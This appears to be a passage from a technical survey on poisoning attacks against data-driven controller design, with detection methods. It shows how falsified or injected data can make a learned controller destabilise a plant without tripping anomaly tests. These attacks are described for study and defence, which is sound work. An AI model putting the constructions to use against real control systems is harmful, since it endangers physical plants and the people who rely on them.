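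Tsuboi and colleagues avoid the sign problem by multiplying the data by a matrix instead of adding a perturbation. Their attacker also knows the system and the design method but doesn't know the data in advance. The attacker replaces each reading x(t) with Tx(t), where T is a fixed matrix. Whatever the inputs were, the altered record describes a system with TAT⁻¹ in place of A and TB in place of B. They guarantee that T preserves a particular anomaly score on any record, but not that it does equal harm on every record. But without noise, an exact LQR design depends only on the system that the altered record describes, so T should do the same harm on every record.

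An attacker who uses a fixed transformation T has to change the data more. The gradient attack raised the suspension model's spectral radius to 1.143 with a total change of only 1.46 (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Tsuboi and colleagues added a penalty that kept T close to the identity matrix. The fixed transformation gave a spectral radius of 1.657 with a total change of 15.55, but only 0.990, which is still stable, with a change of 8.99. In these searches, an attacker who knew the record could destabilise the system with less than a sixth of the change that failed with the fixed transformation.

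### Shifting every eigenvalue

The attacker of Digge and colleagues has the clean record but knows neither the model nor the design method. The attack adds a multiple of each recorded state to the state that followed it,

Z̃ = Z + δX

and leaves X and U alone. Because Z = AX + BU, the altered data obey

Z̃ = (A + δI)X + BU

so the apparent system has A + δI in place of A, and the same B. For any gain K, the apparent closed loop is (A + BK) + δI. Adding δI to a matrix adds δ to each of its eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue λ̃ of the apparent loop therefore corresponds to an eigenvalue λ = λ̃ − δ of the true one. The designer has made sure that |λ̃| < 1. If |δ| is at least 2, then

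|λ| ≥ |δ| − |λ̃| > 2 − 1 = 1

and all the eigenvalues of the true loop lie outside the unit circle.

This proof does not depend on Q, R or the semidefinite program, so it covers both direct and indirect design. It also holds for every controllable plant, including those that are stable without control.

In the one-state system with A = 1.2 and B = 1, δ = −2 makes A appear to be −0.8. The designer sees a system that is stable without control and, with Q = R = 1, computes a gain of 0.46. The closed-loop coefficient appears to be −0.34 but is actually 1.66, so the controlled system is unstable.

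### Keeping the record consistent

The altered matrices are inconsistent with each other if the data come from one continuous experiment. In the two-step record with states 1, 1.2 and 0.44, the state after the first step is still 1.2 in X but has become −0.8 in Z̃. Digge and colleagues note that the simple version suits an attacker who edits stored matrices, or data from separate one-step experiments.

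For a single experiment, they build a consistent trajectory step by step. Write x̃(k) for the altered state and Δ(k) for its difference from the true state, starting with Δ(0) = 0. At each step the attacker finds a vector g(k) with

Xg(k) = Δ(k) and Ug(k) = 0

These weights mix the recorded steps so that the states add up to Δ(k) and the inputs cancel. Mixing the next states with the same weights gives Zg(k) = AΔ(k), so the attacker obtains this product without knowing A. The next difference is

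Δ(k+1) = Zg(k) + δx̃(k)

and substituting it into the system equation gives

x̃(k+1) = (A + δI)x̃(k) + Bu(k)

A system with matrices A + δI and B would have produced the altered record under the designer's inputs. For the two-step record with δ = −2, the states become 1, −0.8 and −0.36. The apparent system is controllable whenever the true one is, so an input that is exciting enough for the true system is also exciting enough for the apparent one, and the designer can compute a gain as usual.

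Clean data determine A and B, so the attacker could also estimate the two matrices first and use them to simulate the apparent system, with the same result. The recursion lets the attacker skip the estimation step, just as direct design does for the designer.

Digge and colleagues tested both versions on the batch reactor, with 15 steps, inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and δ = −2. The designer used a program that looks for a stabilising gain without minimising a cost. The program found a gain each time, but with that gain every eigenvalue of the true loop was outside the unit circle. The result was the same with added noise of up to 0.05. They also examined how |δ| has to scale with the noise to keep every true eigenvalue outside the circle, although an attacker needs only one outside to make the loop unstable.

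In the consistent version, the perturbation grew exponentially during the record because A − 2I has a spectral radius of about 1.58 for the reactor. Over 15 steps, the perturbation grew roughly a thousandfold, while the fastest mode of the reactor, which is itself unstable, grows only about twentyfold. The opposite shift, δ = 2, would have been far more conspicuous because the perturbation would have grown by a factor of about forty million.

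Some growth is unavoidable if the plant is stable without control, because its eigenvalues all have magnitudes below 1 and adding a δ of magnitude 2 or more moves them all outside the unit circle. Sasahara's three water tanks have eigenvalues of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90, which δ = −2 turns into −1.03, −1.04 and −1.10. The fastest mode would grow only about threefold over a 12-step record, but the levels would also jump from one side of equilibrium to the other every tenth of a second, which does not happen in real tanks.

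### How small can the shift be?

Digge and colleagues prove that, within this family of attacks, no shift with |δ| below 2 can defeat every stabilising gain. Because the system is controllable, some gain K places all the eigenvalues of A + BK at −δ/2, which puts all the apparent eigenvalues at δ/2. Both values have magnitude |δ|/2, which is below 1, so this gain stabilises both the true system and the apparent one.

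The proof shows only that a safe gain exists, and the designer has no particular reason to choose it. A smaller shift can be enough against a designer who computes a specific gain. If that gain places the apparent eigenvalues near 0, the true ones are near −δ, so |δ| only has to be slightly above 1 to destabilize the system. LQR design with a small input weight can produce such gains, as it did for the tanks.

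When the apparent closed-loop eigenvalues are positive, a negative δ of even smaller magnitude can destabilize the system. In the one-state system with A = 1.2, B = 1 and Q = R = 1, δ = −0.82 is enough. The apparent closed-loop eigenvalue is then 0.18, while the true one is just over 1.

Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do better by shifting the data only in the directions closest to instability. The attacker would need to estimate the closed loop's eigenvectors, which requires a good guess at the gain the designer will compute. They leave this for future work.

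An attacker can reverse the sign of every state reading with even less knowledge than the eigenvalue shift requires. This attack is the transformation of Tsuboi and colleagues with T = −I. It needs neither a model nor a stored record, and it changes each reading by twice its size. For a one-state system that is unstable without control, it also defeats every stabilising gain. The apparent loop is A − BK and the true loop is A + BK. If both had magnitude below 1, their average, A, would too, but the system is unstable without control, so A does not.

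The same argument applies to the trace when there are n states, so the attack defeats every stabilising gain if |trace(A)| is at least n. The batch reactor has four states and a trace of 3.25, so the argument does not cover it. On a stable plant, the sign reversal may only weaken the control. With A = 0.5, B = 1 and Q = R = 1, for example, the true closed-loop eigenvalue becomes 0.77, which is still stable.

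### Inventing a system

Anand's attacker discards the true readings altogether. In their place, the designer receives the output of an invented system driven by the real inputs:

x̃(t+1) = Ãx̃(t) + B̃u(t), with x̃(0) = 0

The attacker starts by choosing a gain K̄ that would destabilise the true plant, and then builds Ã and B̃ so that K̄ looks like an excellent choice. For three states and one input, with K̄ = [k₁, k₂, k₃], the matrices are

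Ã = κ[0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1; −k₁, −k₂, −k₃]

B̃ = κ[0; 0; 1]

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Applying K̄ cancels the last row of Ã:

Ã + B̃K̄ = κ[0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 0, 0]

All the eigenvalues of this matrix are zero, so K̄ appears to bring the system to rest within three steps. When the system has several inputs, Anand uses the average of the rows of K̄ in the same way.

The factor κ lets the record pass Anand's detector. The invented system's output shrinks at least in proportion to κ, so a small enough κ works for any positive detection threshold.

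The attacker can compute each false reading from the inputs applied so far, so this attack works on a live sensor channel. But the attacker must also know that K̄ destabilises the true plant. With an earlier clean record, the attacker can check this the way a designer tests a proposed gain. Without one, a very large gain would be a reasonable guess.

Anand proves that K̄ is feasible, meaning that the designer's program could return it. The program could also return any other gain that stabilises the invented system, and some of these may stabilise the true plant. Suppose the true system is again A = 1.2, B = 1 and the attacker chooses K̄ = −2.3, which gives a true loop of −1.1. The invented system is then x̃(t+1) = κ(2.3x̃(t) + u(t)). A designer who computes the LQR gain with Q = R = 1 gets the following:

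| κ | Gains that stabilise the invented system | LQR gain | True loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.3 to −1.3 | −1.94 | −0.74, stable |
| 0.5 | −4.3 to −0.3 | −1.07 | 0.13, stable |
| 0.1 | −12.3 to 7.7 | −0.02 | 1.18, unstable |

K̄ is feasible for every κ in the table, but the designer never chooses it. With κ = 0.1, the attack succeeds instead because the invented system settles quickly on its own, so the designer applies almost no control, and the true system is unstable without control. If the true system were stable on its own, such a small gain would do no harm.

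The plant in Anand's example has three states and is stable by itself. The record has 16 steps, and the chosen gain is K̄ = [0.01, 2.67, −3.27] in the sign convention u = Kx. With these rounded entries, the true loop has a spectral radius just below 1, so the unrounded gain presumably destabilises it only slightly. Anand does not report which gain the designer's program returns from the false data. The example therefore shows how to construct the attack, but not how often it would succeed.

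### Raising the cost from data alone

Anand's other attack requires the complete clean record. The attacker maximises the apparent cost while staying under the detector's threshold. This joint problem is not convex, because the readings multiply the program's unknowns L and S or enter the same constraints. Anand therefore alternates between two easier steps. The first solves the designer's program for the current readings. The second holds L and S fixed and changes the readings to increase trace(QXL) + trace(S), within the program's constraints and the detector's limit.

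On a simulated three-state plant with Q = I and R = 1, three rounds of the attack raised the closed-loop H2 cost from 61.7 to 244.5. This is an increase of 296%, though Anand describes it as about 400%. Anand defines the H2 cost as a norm, the square root of the quadratic cost that LQR minimises. If both figures are norms, the quadratic cost rose almost sixteenfold. The plant is stable without control, and its H2 cost with no controller would be about 77, far lower than the cost after the attack.

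The detector had a loose threshold of 10^1.5, which allowed the altered state readings to be up to about 32 times as large as the inputs, measured over the whole record.

Altered readings can also make the rows of Γ linearly dependent, which would alert a designer who knows that the inputs were exciting enough. To avoid this, Anand considers adding the same constant to every reading. The rows then stay independent as long as no combination of the recorded inputs and states is constant over time. Anand gives no cost figures for this restricted attack.

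### Knowledge against size

Attackers who know less generally make larger changes, as the following table shows:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Size of the change | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (Sasahara) | System, design method, record | 0.001% to 1% of the largest entry | Instability in simulation |
| Gradient attack on a simulated record (Sasahara) | System, design method | Typically 10 to 100 times larger | Instability in simulation |
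| Fixed transformation (Tsuboi and colleagues) | System, design method | Over six times the gradient attack's total on one model | Instability in simulation |
| Eigenvalue shift (Digge and colleagues) | Record | Twice the preceding state, or exponential growth | Instability under every stabilising gain |
| Invented system (Anand) | Inputs and a destabilising gain | The whole state record | A destabilising gain becomes possible |

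The published attacks follow this pattern, but other attacks need not. A data-only attacker could compute A and B from clean data, guess the design method and weights, and run the gradient attack with small changes. Russo and Proutiere's attacker worked much like this against the batch reactor. Digge and colleagues need large changes mainly because they want to defeat every gain the designer might choose. Not knowing the design method therefore hinders the attacker more than not having a model, at least when the data are clean. With noisy data, the estimates of A and B would contain errors, and a small perturbation computed from them might fail.

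Sasahara uses "bounded perturbation" for a change whose limit is set in advance and small compared with the data. The data-only attacks fit this description poorly, although each is bounded in the literal sense that any change to a finite record has a largest entry. The simple eigenvalue shift has a limit set in advance, but in a slowly varying record it is about 200% of the largest entry. The consistent version has no limit that holds for every record length when A + δI is unstable. For the reactor, going from 15 steps to 30 would increase the growth from about a thousandfold to about a millionfold. The invented system's output has no fixed relation to the true readings.

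A robustness guarantee that covers changes of up to 1% does not protect against a 200% change. The success of a 200% change also does not show that the design is sensitive to small errors, since a designer who receives data from a different system will compute a gain for that system. Evidence of that sensitivity comes from the gradient attacks, whose attacker knows far more. The data-only attacks raise a separate question, whether a designer can tell that the data describe the wrong system.

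## What can an attacker do through the running system instead of the records?

An attacker who can push on the plant, through an actuator or an outside force such as wind, can do harm without falsifying data. If the designer has fixed the gain, a push of limited size makes a stable linear loop perform worse but cannot make it unstable. If the controller is still learning, the same push can change the gain it learns, and the loop can become unstable after the attacker stops pushing.

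### Disturbing a controller whose gain is fixed

Suppose the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.4 at every step and the attacker adds a disturbance d(t):

x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ 0.05

Each push fades step by step, like a false reading fed to a finished controller, so in the long run the state stays within

0.05(1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.083

The attacker reaches this limit by pushing at full strength in the same direction every time. Full-strength pushes in random directions typically move the state by only 0.055. The same pushes could move the state further in a slower loop, by 5 if A + BK were 0.99 instead of 0.4. The argument also works for systems with several state variables, because the powers of A + BK shrink to zero and their sum is finite.

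The state stays bounded only if the disturbance has a limit that does not grow with the state. If the attacker could apply d = 0.7x without limit, the closed-loop multiplier would become 1.1 and the state would grow. The actuator must also be strong enough to counter the disturbance. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.1u(t) and the actuator can deliver at most 0.4 in either direction. It can then move the next state by at most 0.04, so a steady disturbance of 0.05 makes the state grow without bound, whatever the gain.

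An attacker can find the worst disturbance without knowing the gain. *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (Ghai, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker knows A and B but can only watch what the controller does. Each disturbance is a weighted sum of the controller's recent inputs, and the attacker revises the weights after every step. Maximising a quadratic cost is not a convex problem, so simple gradient steps have no guarantee. The method instead maximises a quadratic function inside a ball at each step, a well-studied problem with an efficient global solution. The average gap to the best fixed weights shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T steps. In tests on random linear systems and a simulated drone, the method did more harm than sinusoidal, random and gradient-based disturbances.

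### Designing for noise and an adversary together

Ordinary LQR gives the best average performance under random noise, and H-infinity control minimises the largest cost that a disturbance of given energy can cause. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, combine the two. The system is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) + d(t)

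where w is random noise with mean zero and d is the adversary's disturbance. The adversary sees the states, inputs and noise up to the present, and the average of ‖d‖² may not exceed a budget. The designer wants the gain with the lowest expected cost under the worst such d. With no budget this is LQR, and with no noise it is H-infinity control.

Lee and colleagues first replace the budget with a price c that the adversary pays per unit of squared disturbance. The best gain then has the same form as in LQR,

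K = −(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

but M comes from a pair of equations:

V = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

M = V + V(cI − V)⁻¹V

As c grows, the last term vanishes, leaving the ordinary Riccati equation. If c is too low, no controller can keep the cost finite, and the limiting value of c gives the H-infinity controller. The adversary's best disturbance is (cI − V)⁻¹V((A + BK)x + w). In a system with one state, this pushes the state further in the direction it is already moving. A binary search finds the value of c at which this disturbance uses exactly the budget.

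The one-state system with a = 1.1, b = 0.1, Q = 1 and R = 0.01 shows what the combination gains. The noise has variance 1 and the price is 4, which corresponds to a budget of 1.15. The last three columns give the average cost per step:

| Controller | Gain | Loop | Noise only | Adversary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | −7.03 | 0.40 | 1.77 | 4.73 | 9.15 |
| Adversarially robust | −8.73 | 0.23 | 1.86 | 3.40 | 8.45 |
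| H-infinity | −11 | 0 | 2.21 | 2.55 | 9.50 |

Here the adversarially robust gain has a quadratic cost about 5% higher than LQR's when there is no adversary. With an adversary present, LQR's cost is about 8% higher than the robust gain's. H-infinity control performs worst against the combination of noise and an adversary because it ignores the noise.

The main theorems of Lee and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the extra cost when there is no adversary. For large c, both bounds fall as 1/c². In the example, doubling c from 4 to 8 cuts the extra cost from 4.7% to 1.0%. The upper bound grows when the inputs have little influence on some part of the state, and the lower bound grows when disturbances strongly influence the closed loop. A designer could therefore judge from the system matrices whether robustness will add much to the cost, although the constants are too loose to give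 a usable figure.

Simulations matched the first trend. In a two-state integrator, the gap between LQR and the robust controller narrowed as the coupling that lets the input reach the first state grew from 0.3 to 1.2. On a linear model of a Boeing 747, LQR did best under pure noise, and the robust controller did almost as well. The robust controller did best against the worst-case adversary and also when the noise had a slowly drifting mean, although it wasn't designed for that case.

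None of this protects against false data. In the one-state example, the H-infinity gain is −a/b, the same as LQR with negligible input weight. A gain this strong suppresses disturbances well but leaves less room for error in the model. A false change of 0.048 in the reading that determines b is enough to destabilise the H-infinity design, while ordinary LQR with R = 0.01 tolerates 0.089.

### Disturbing the system while the controller learns

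The attacker can instead act during the experiment and stop before the controller goes into service. If the attacker injects feedback a = Fx, the data come from a system with state matrix A + B_aF, so any method that correctly learns the optimal gain will learn the gain for that system. The attacker does not need to know whether the designer uses least squares, a semidefinite program or reinforcement learning.

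Fotiadis and colleagues mainly use this idea for defence, with a defender misleading an attacker who is learning to disturb the system. They cover the reverse case, in which an attacker misleads a designer who is learning a regulator, in a short subsection without simulations. They had studied this reverse case in a 2024 conference paper, with simulations but no proof of convergence.

In the mirror case, which is in continuous time, the designer arrives at

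K(F) = −R⁻¹BᵀM

where M solves the perturbed Riccati equation

(A + B_aF)ᵀM + M(A + B_aF) + Q − MBR⁻¹BᵀM = 0

As before, the attacker chooses F to minimise ‖K(F) − K̄‖² + trace(FᵀHF), which weighs the distance from the target gain K̄ against the strength of the feedback. F affects K only through the solution of the Riccati equation, so there is no simple formula for the best F.

The algorithm repeats three steps. It solves the Riccati equation for M with the current F. It then solves a Lyapunov-type linear equation for a matrix Π, which gives the sensitivity of the attacker's objective to changes in the Riccati equation. Finally, it moves F part of the way towards −H⁻¹B_aᵀMΠ. Fotiadis and colleagues prove that each round is a gradient step on the objective, scaled by H⁻¹. With a small enough step size, the objective never rises and the gradient tends to zero.

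The proof for the defender's problem also requires the target gain to be close enough to the one the attacker would otherwise learn. The mirror case doesn't need this condition if the attacker's inputs act only in directions that the designer's inputs can reach. The designer could then cancel any injected feedback, so an optimal gain always exists, and every target K̄ has a best F.

Convergence here means reaching a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best attack. For the defender's problem, the algorithm provably reaches a minimum if the penalty is large enough. But a large penalty also keeps the injected feedback weak, so this guarantee is least useful to an attacker who wants to deceive the learner strongly.

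### Why a cautious designer can be easier to mislead

The one-state system with a = 1.1, b = 0.1 and Q = 1 shows what such an injection can do. Suppose the attacker adds −0.5x to the next state at every step of the experiment. The plant then behaves like one with a = 0.6, which settles by itself. The designer computes a gain for that plant, and the attacker stops:

| Input weight | Injected feedback | Apparent a | Learned gain | Apparent loop | True loop afterwards |
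|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | None | 1.1 | −2.26 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| R = 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.09 | 0.59 | 1.09, unstable |
| R = 0.01 | None | 1.1 | −7.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| R = 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −3.27 | 0.27 | 0.77, stable |

With R = 1, input is penalized heavily and the plant seems stable without it, so the designer's controller hardly acts. With R = 0.01, the penalty is small enough that the designer uses input to speed up the plant's response, and this happens to be enough to stabilize the true plant.

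With R = 1, an injected feedback of about −0.095 brings the true loop to the edge of instability, while with R = 0.01 it takes about −0.90. Raising R from 0.01 to 1 also barely helps against a falsified reading of b, since the tolerated error rises only from 0.089 to 0.091. A penalty on input is therefore not a general protection, because it guards against gains that are too strong and the injected feedback produces one that is too weak.

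Adding −0.5 to the state matrix is the same change as an eigenvalue shift in stored data, but the attacker must apply it physically. In a larger system, adding the same multiple of the identity matrix to A would require the attacker to act on every state independently. The attacker must also maintain the change for the whole experiment, or the data will come from two different systems.

The feedback may have to be strong. In one example from Fotiadis and colleagues, a defender protects the system ẋ = −x from an attacker whose optimal disturbance would destabilise it. To make the attacker learn a harmless gain of 0.2, the defender has to apply u = −4.1x while the attacker is learning, which makes the system decay about five times as fast as normal. Someone who knew roughly how the system usually behaves would find this odd.

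### What the aircraft simulation found

The simulation of the defender's case used a five-state linear model of the ADMIRE benchmark aircraft, already stabilised by an LQR gain. The attacker controlled two actuators and wanted to learn the feedback that would maximise the disturbance to the aircraft minus a penalty on the attacker's own effort, with weight 0.6. The defender aimed for an attack gain of zero, and the algorithm settled after about 3,500 iterations.

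Nine of the ten entries of the learned attack gain fell to less than 28% of their original size, and the tenth fell only to 94%. Two published learning algorithms, one given B_a and the other not, both converged to the gain the defender had predicted, which supports the claim that the learning method makes no difference.

The benefit to the aircraft depended on how strong the attack was to begin with. The next table gives the total squared deviation of the state for different penalties on the attacker's effort:

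| Penalty on the attacker's effort | Without deception | With deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unstable | 0.00795 |
| 0.4 | 0.02284 | 0.00792 |
| 0.6 | 0.00823 | 0.00791 |
| 0.8 | 0.00806 | 0.00791 |

The deviation fell by only about 4% at 0.6, the setting for which the gains shrank so much, but the undeceived attack was doing little harm there. It fell by about 65% at 0.4, and at 0.2 the deception turned a destabilising attack into a mild one. The defender also does not need to know the attacker's objective exactly, since the same injected feedback still suppressed the attack when the attacker's weights were several times larger than the defender had assumed.

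These results make the mirror attack plausible because the two problems share most of their mathematics, but they do not show how much feedback an attacker would need to make a designer learn a destabilising gain for an aircraft.

### Misleading a controller that plans from recent data

A predictive controller repeatedly plans the next stretch of inputs, applies the first part of the plan and then plans again, rather than computing one gain and keeping it. The data-driven version needs a recording made in advance, which takes the place of a model, and a short window of the latest measurements, which shows the system's current state. At each planning step, the controller searches for a mixture of recorded segments that matches the latest window and then continues with good behavior.

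In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) alter the output readings in the window and leave the recording clean. They argue that live data are usually checked less than a stored recording, and that an attacker can influence a sensor through its surroundings even if its signal is encrypted. The attacker picks a sequence of inputs they want the controller to apply, then looks for the perturbation that brings the controller's plan closest to it. The perturbation's size can be at most a fixed fraction of the size of the readings in the window.

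Yu and colleagues differentiate the optimality conditions of the planning problem, much as the gradient attacks on stored data do for the designer's problem. This gives a linear approximation, and the best attack on it is easy to compute because the attacker just moves the readings as far as allowed in the most harmful direction. The attacker needs to know everything about the controller, including its penalty weights.

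The attack was tested on two masses joined by springs and on a simulated quadrotor flying a circle. The controller used windows of six steps and planned 25 steps ahead. On the quadrotor, the attack raised the tracking error to more than ten times what random perturbations of the same size caused. The spring system was less sensitive.

This attack, which Yu and colleagues call poisoning, is more like falsifying measurements on a finished controller. A false reading leaves the window after six steps and changes nothing that the controller keeps. The bound for a fixed gain still does not apply directly, because the permitted perturbation grows with the readings. An attacker who may add 10% to every reading is applying a form of feedback, which can in principle destabilise a loop.

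Bhowmik, Bopardikar and Hespanha, in *Data-Driven Robust Control Under Input-Output Stealthy Attacks*, study how a controller should account for such interference. In their game, the defender chooses a plan to minimise tracking error and control effort, and the attacker alters the recent outputs and the inputs to maximise them. The data recorded in advance are again free of tampering. The defender knows only an upper limit on the size of natural disturbances, while the attacker knows the actual disturbance and can alter the data by as much as a disturbance within that limit could explain. If the attacker goes further, the defender detects the attack and wins.

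The result is a set of sufficient conditions for a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by making a small change to their own. The defender's strategy is a security policy, a plan chosen for the worst attack and disturbance consistent with the measurements. Bhowmik and colleagues note that the conditions fail if disturbances can completely mask an attack.

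In simulations of a cart-like system with a position and a velocity, the attacker could do less harm when the actual disturbance was at its permitted maximum of 0.01 than when it was zero, as one would expect, since the attacker had less room to hide. The two runs also used windows of different lengths, nine steps and five, so the disturbance may not explain the whole difference. The theory covers a single plan over a finite period, so it does not establish that a controller that keeps replanning would stay stable.

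### Attacking a controller that keeps learning

An adaptive controller updates its estimates of A and B while it runs. This could help, because fresh measurements could correct an earlier error, or it could make matters worse, because a wrong estimate leads to wrong inputs, which drive the state further from where it should be. *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks (Extended Version)* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2020) sets out both arguments and studies an attacker who alters past states in the controller's database while the system is running. The attacker leaves the current reading unchanged, since a change to it would be easy to notice.

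The controller studied here estimates A and B by least squares and builds a confidence set around the estimate that contains the true values with high probability. It then picks the pair in the set with the lowest predicted cost and applies the optimal gain for that pair. With clean data, the regret, which is the total extra cost compared with a controller that knows A and B, grows only as √T over T steps, so the average extra cost per step tends to zero.

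False data can move the confidence set away from the true parameter values. In simulations of 8,000 steps, repeated 50 times, the unmodified controller's regret appeared to grow in proportion to the number of steps, meaning that it incurred roughly the same extra control cost at each step. Continued learning did not correct this while the attacker kept altering the database.

However, the simulated plant had a = b = 0.001, so its state falls almost to zero within one step without any control. The optimal gain is about −0.00001, which means the best controller does practically nothing. The experiment shows that false data can cause lasting waste, but not whether it could destabilise a plant that depends on its controller.

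Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort propose to enlarge the confidence set by an amount that depends on the largest change the attacker could make. This keeps the true values inside the set but makes the choice of gain less precise. They claim in the introduction that the corrected controller's regret is proportional to T, but later in the paper they claim that it grows more slowly. Only slower growth would mean that the controller eventually recovers.

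Stronger guarantees are possible when the attacker can only disturb the plant, and only by a bounded amount. Liu and Chen (2023), in *Data-Driven Adversarial Online Control for Unknown Linear Systems*, prove that a controller can learn from data under arbitrary bounded disturbances with regret of about T^(2/3) over T steps. At that rate, cutting the extra cost per step tenfold takes about a thousand times as many steps. The controller first explores, then uses the results to reconstruct what an undisturbed recording would have looked like, and then adjusts its inputs to the disturbances it infers. If it starts with an undisturbed recording, the regret falls to √T.

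The proof assumes that the plant is stable without control, which excludes the one-state example with a = 1.1. Liu and Chen also measure regret against the best controller of a certain type facing the same sequence of disturbances, so regret excludes any cost that no such controller could have avoided. This comparison does not fit an attacker who injects feedback, because a different controller would have produced different states and therefore different disturbances.

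## Can tampered data be detected?

A designer who has only the dataset can check whether some linear system fits it and whether the errors of the best fit look like ordinary noise. These checks can detect gradient attacks, which change each reading separately, but if an attacker supplies a convincing record of a different plant, the designer needs information from outside the dataset to detect it.

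### Checking whether a linear system fits

Without noise, untampered data satisfy Z = ÂX + B̂U exactly for some Â and B̂, so tampering can be detected by checking whether the equations have an exact solution. The check needs more than n + m steps. If the rows of Γ are independent, a record of exactly n + m steps fits some system whatever the readings are, so the two-step record of the one-state system is too short. Suppose the engineer records a third step without input, in which the state goes from 0.44 to 0.528. If an attacker changes only the 0.44 to 1.34, the first step gives A = 1.2 but the third gives A = 0.39. To pass the check, the attacker must also change 0.528 to 1.608, and then A = 1.2 and B = 0.1 fit all three steps exactly.

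When the data are noisy, no system fits them exactly, so the designer compares the residuals, the errors of the best fit, with the expected noise. Tsuboi and colleagues use an anomaly score, the smallest possible sum of squared residuals, weighted by the noise covariance. In their test on the suspension model, they calculated the score assuming noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise of that size alone would give a 15-step record a score of about 36. The iterated gradient attack produced scores of about 3,000 with a relative limit of 1% and about 22,000 with a limit of 20%. A designer who knew the noise level would catch both. But when the attacker applied the same transformation to all the state readings, the score stayed at zero, apart from rounding error.

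### What statistical tests can reveal

Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studies detection when the designer estimates A and B by least squares from noisy data. If the true system had produced the altered record, the noise would have had to differ from the real noise by

Δ_W = Δ_Z − AΔ_X − BΔ_U

Up to its sign, Δ_W is the same mismatch that makes altered data harmful in direct design. To go unnoticed, an attacker has to make the real noise plus Δ_W look like ordinary noise.

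The simplest attack replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. Tests on the inputs alone don't detect this. But the false inputs are unrelated to the states, so if the plant is stable, the estimate of B tends to zero as the record grows. Russo proposes a partial F-test, which measures how much the inputs help explain the states. For the system x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.5u(t) with noise of variance 1 and 100 steps, the statistic was 29 with the true inputs and 0.62 with the false ones. Values below about 3.9 are not significant at the 5% level, which is suspicious if the designer knows that the inputs affect the plant.

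With a noise standard deviation of 10, even 1,000 steps gave only 0.84 for the clean record and 0.20 for the altered one. Russo counts this as a detectable difference, but neither value is significant, so both records would look suspect under the test. A designer who kept a separate copy of the inputs could compare the two copies instead.

Two further tests use the residuals. The first, for a designer who knows the noise covariance, checks whether the sum of squared residuals is too large, because an attack that is independent of the noise can only raise the expected sum. The proof does not cover an attacker who reads the record before altering it, since such an attack can depend on the noise, but Russo's simulations suggest that the test still works. The second test checks for correlation between successive residuals. If A = 1.2 and an attacker adds 0.1 to one reading, the implied noise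 rises by 0.1 in the step that ends at that reading and falls by 0.12 in the next, a pattern that genuine noise does not have.

Russo compares two attacks on a model with four states and one input, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. One attack maximises the residuals to increase the estimation error indirectly, and is constrained only by a limit on the size of the changes. The residual test easily detects this attack even when the changes are small, because the attack maximises the quantity that the test measures.

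The other attack maximises the estimation error directly, while keeping the test results close to those of the clean record. It can change the states and inputs by at most a fraction δ of the size of the clean signals. The sum of squared residuals, the F-statistic and the residual correlations at lags of 1 to 25 steps can each change by at most the same fraction. For a 500-step record, the attacker must choose 2,504 numbers, and ten attempts on one record took about seven hours.

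With δ = 5%, the average error had a norm of about 2 in A and 0.15 in B. This was more than twice the effect of the easily detected attack, yet the test statistics showed nothing unusual. The comparison does not show how much the extra constraints limited the attacker, because the two attacks had different objectives and used records of different lengths.

The residual sum for such a record varies naturally by about 3%, so even a designer who knows the noise variance exactly would have trouble noticing a 5% change. A 10% change would probably stand out. At larger values of δ, the residuals also developed isolated peaks, which a designer might notice by checking the residuals one by one.

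Russo measured errors in the estimates but did not compute controllers from those estimates, so the results do not show how often the attack would destabilise a plant. The attack also requires altering the inputs, which the designer may have on file.

### When the record fits another plant

A test that uses only the dataset cannot distinguish an altered record from an honest one if the altered record is exactly what some other controllable plant would have produced. The test must give the same result for both, so flagging the altered record would also mean raising a false alarm on an identical, honest record from that other plant. This is true however long the record is. Digge and colleagues construct such altered records by shifting every eigenvalue.

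Tampering can still be hard to detect when the system is noisy. Tsuboi and colleagues consider attackers who multiply each state reading by a matrix and add an offset, both of which may change over time. They assume the designer knows nothing about B and prove, under mild conditions on what is known about A, that such an attack preserves the anomaly score on every possible record only if it has no offset and uses the same matrix T throughout. T must also preserve the noise covariance and turn every A that the designer considers possible into one the designer also considers possible.

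The apparent state matrix, TAT⁻¹, has the same eigenvalues as A, so the designer can't detect the tampering from knowing how fast the plant's modes grow or decay. Knowledge of individual entries of A might reveal it. For example, if one water tank does not feed another, the corresponding entry of A is zero, and most transformations would make it nonzero.

### When some sensors are protected

Shinohara and colleagues study a noise-free model in which the plant has outputs y = Cx, one for each sensor. The inputs and some of the output records are protected, and the designer knows which output records these are. The attacker can write anything into the remaining output records.

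The paper proves that if even one sensor is unprotected, the designer cannot be certain of detecting an attack on it. Suppose the third sensor is unprotected, and consider a second plant with the same dynamics whose third sensor measures y₃ + αy₁ instead of y₃. If an attacker subtracts αy₁ from the second plant's third record, the result is identical to the first plant's clean record. The designer then cannot tell which plant produced the data, even knowing that the attacker altered at most one sensor.

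With a known model, extra sensors can solve this problem. If three thermometers measure the temperature of the same tank and one gives false readings, the operator can identify it because the other two agree. In general, the operator can uniquely identify attacks on up to s sensors exactly when the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2s are removed, according to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026). But comparing the thermometers works only because the operator knows that they measure the same thing, which a dataset alone does not establish.

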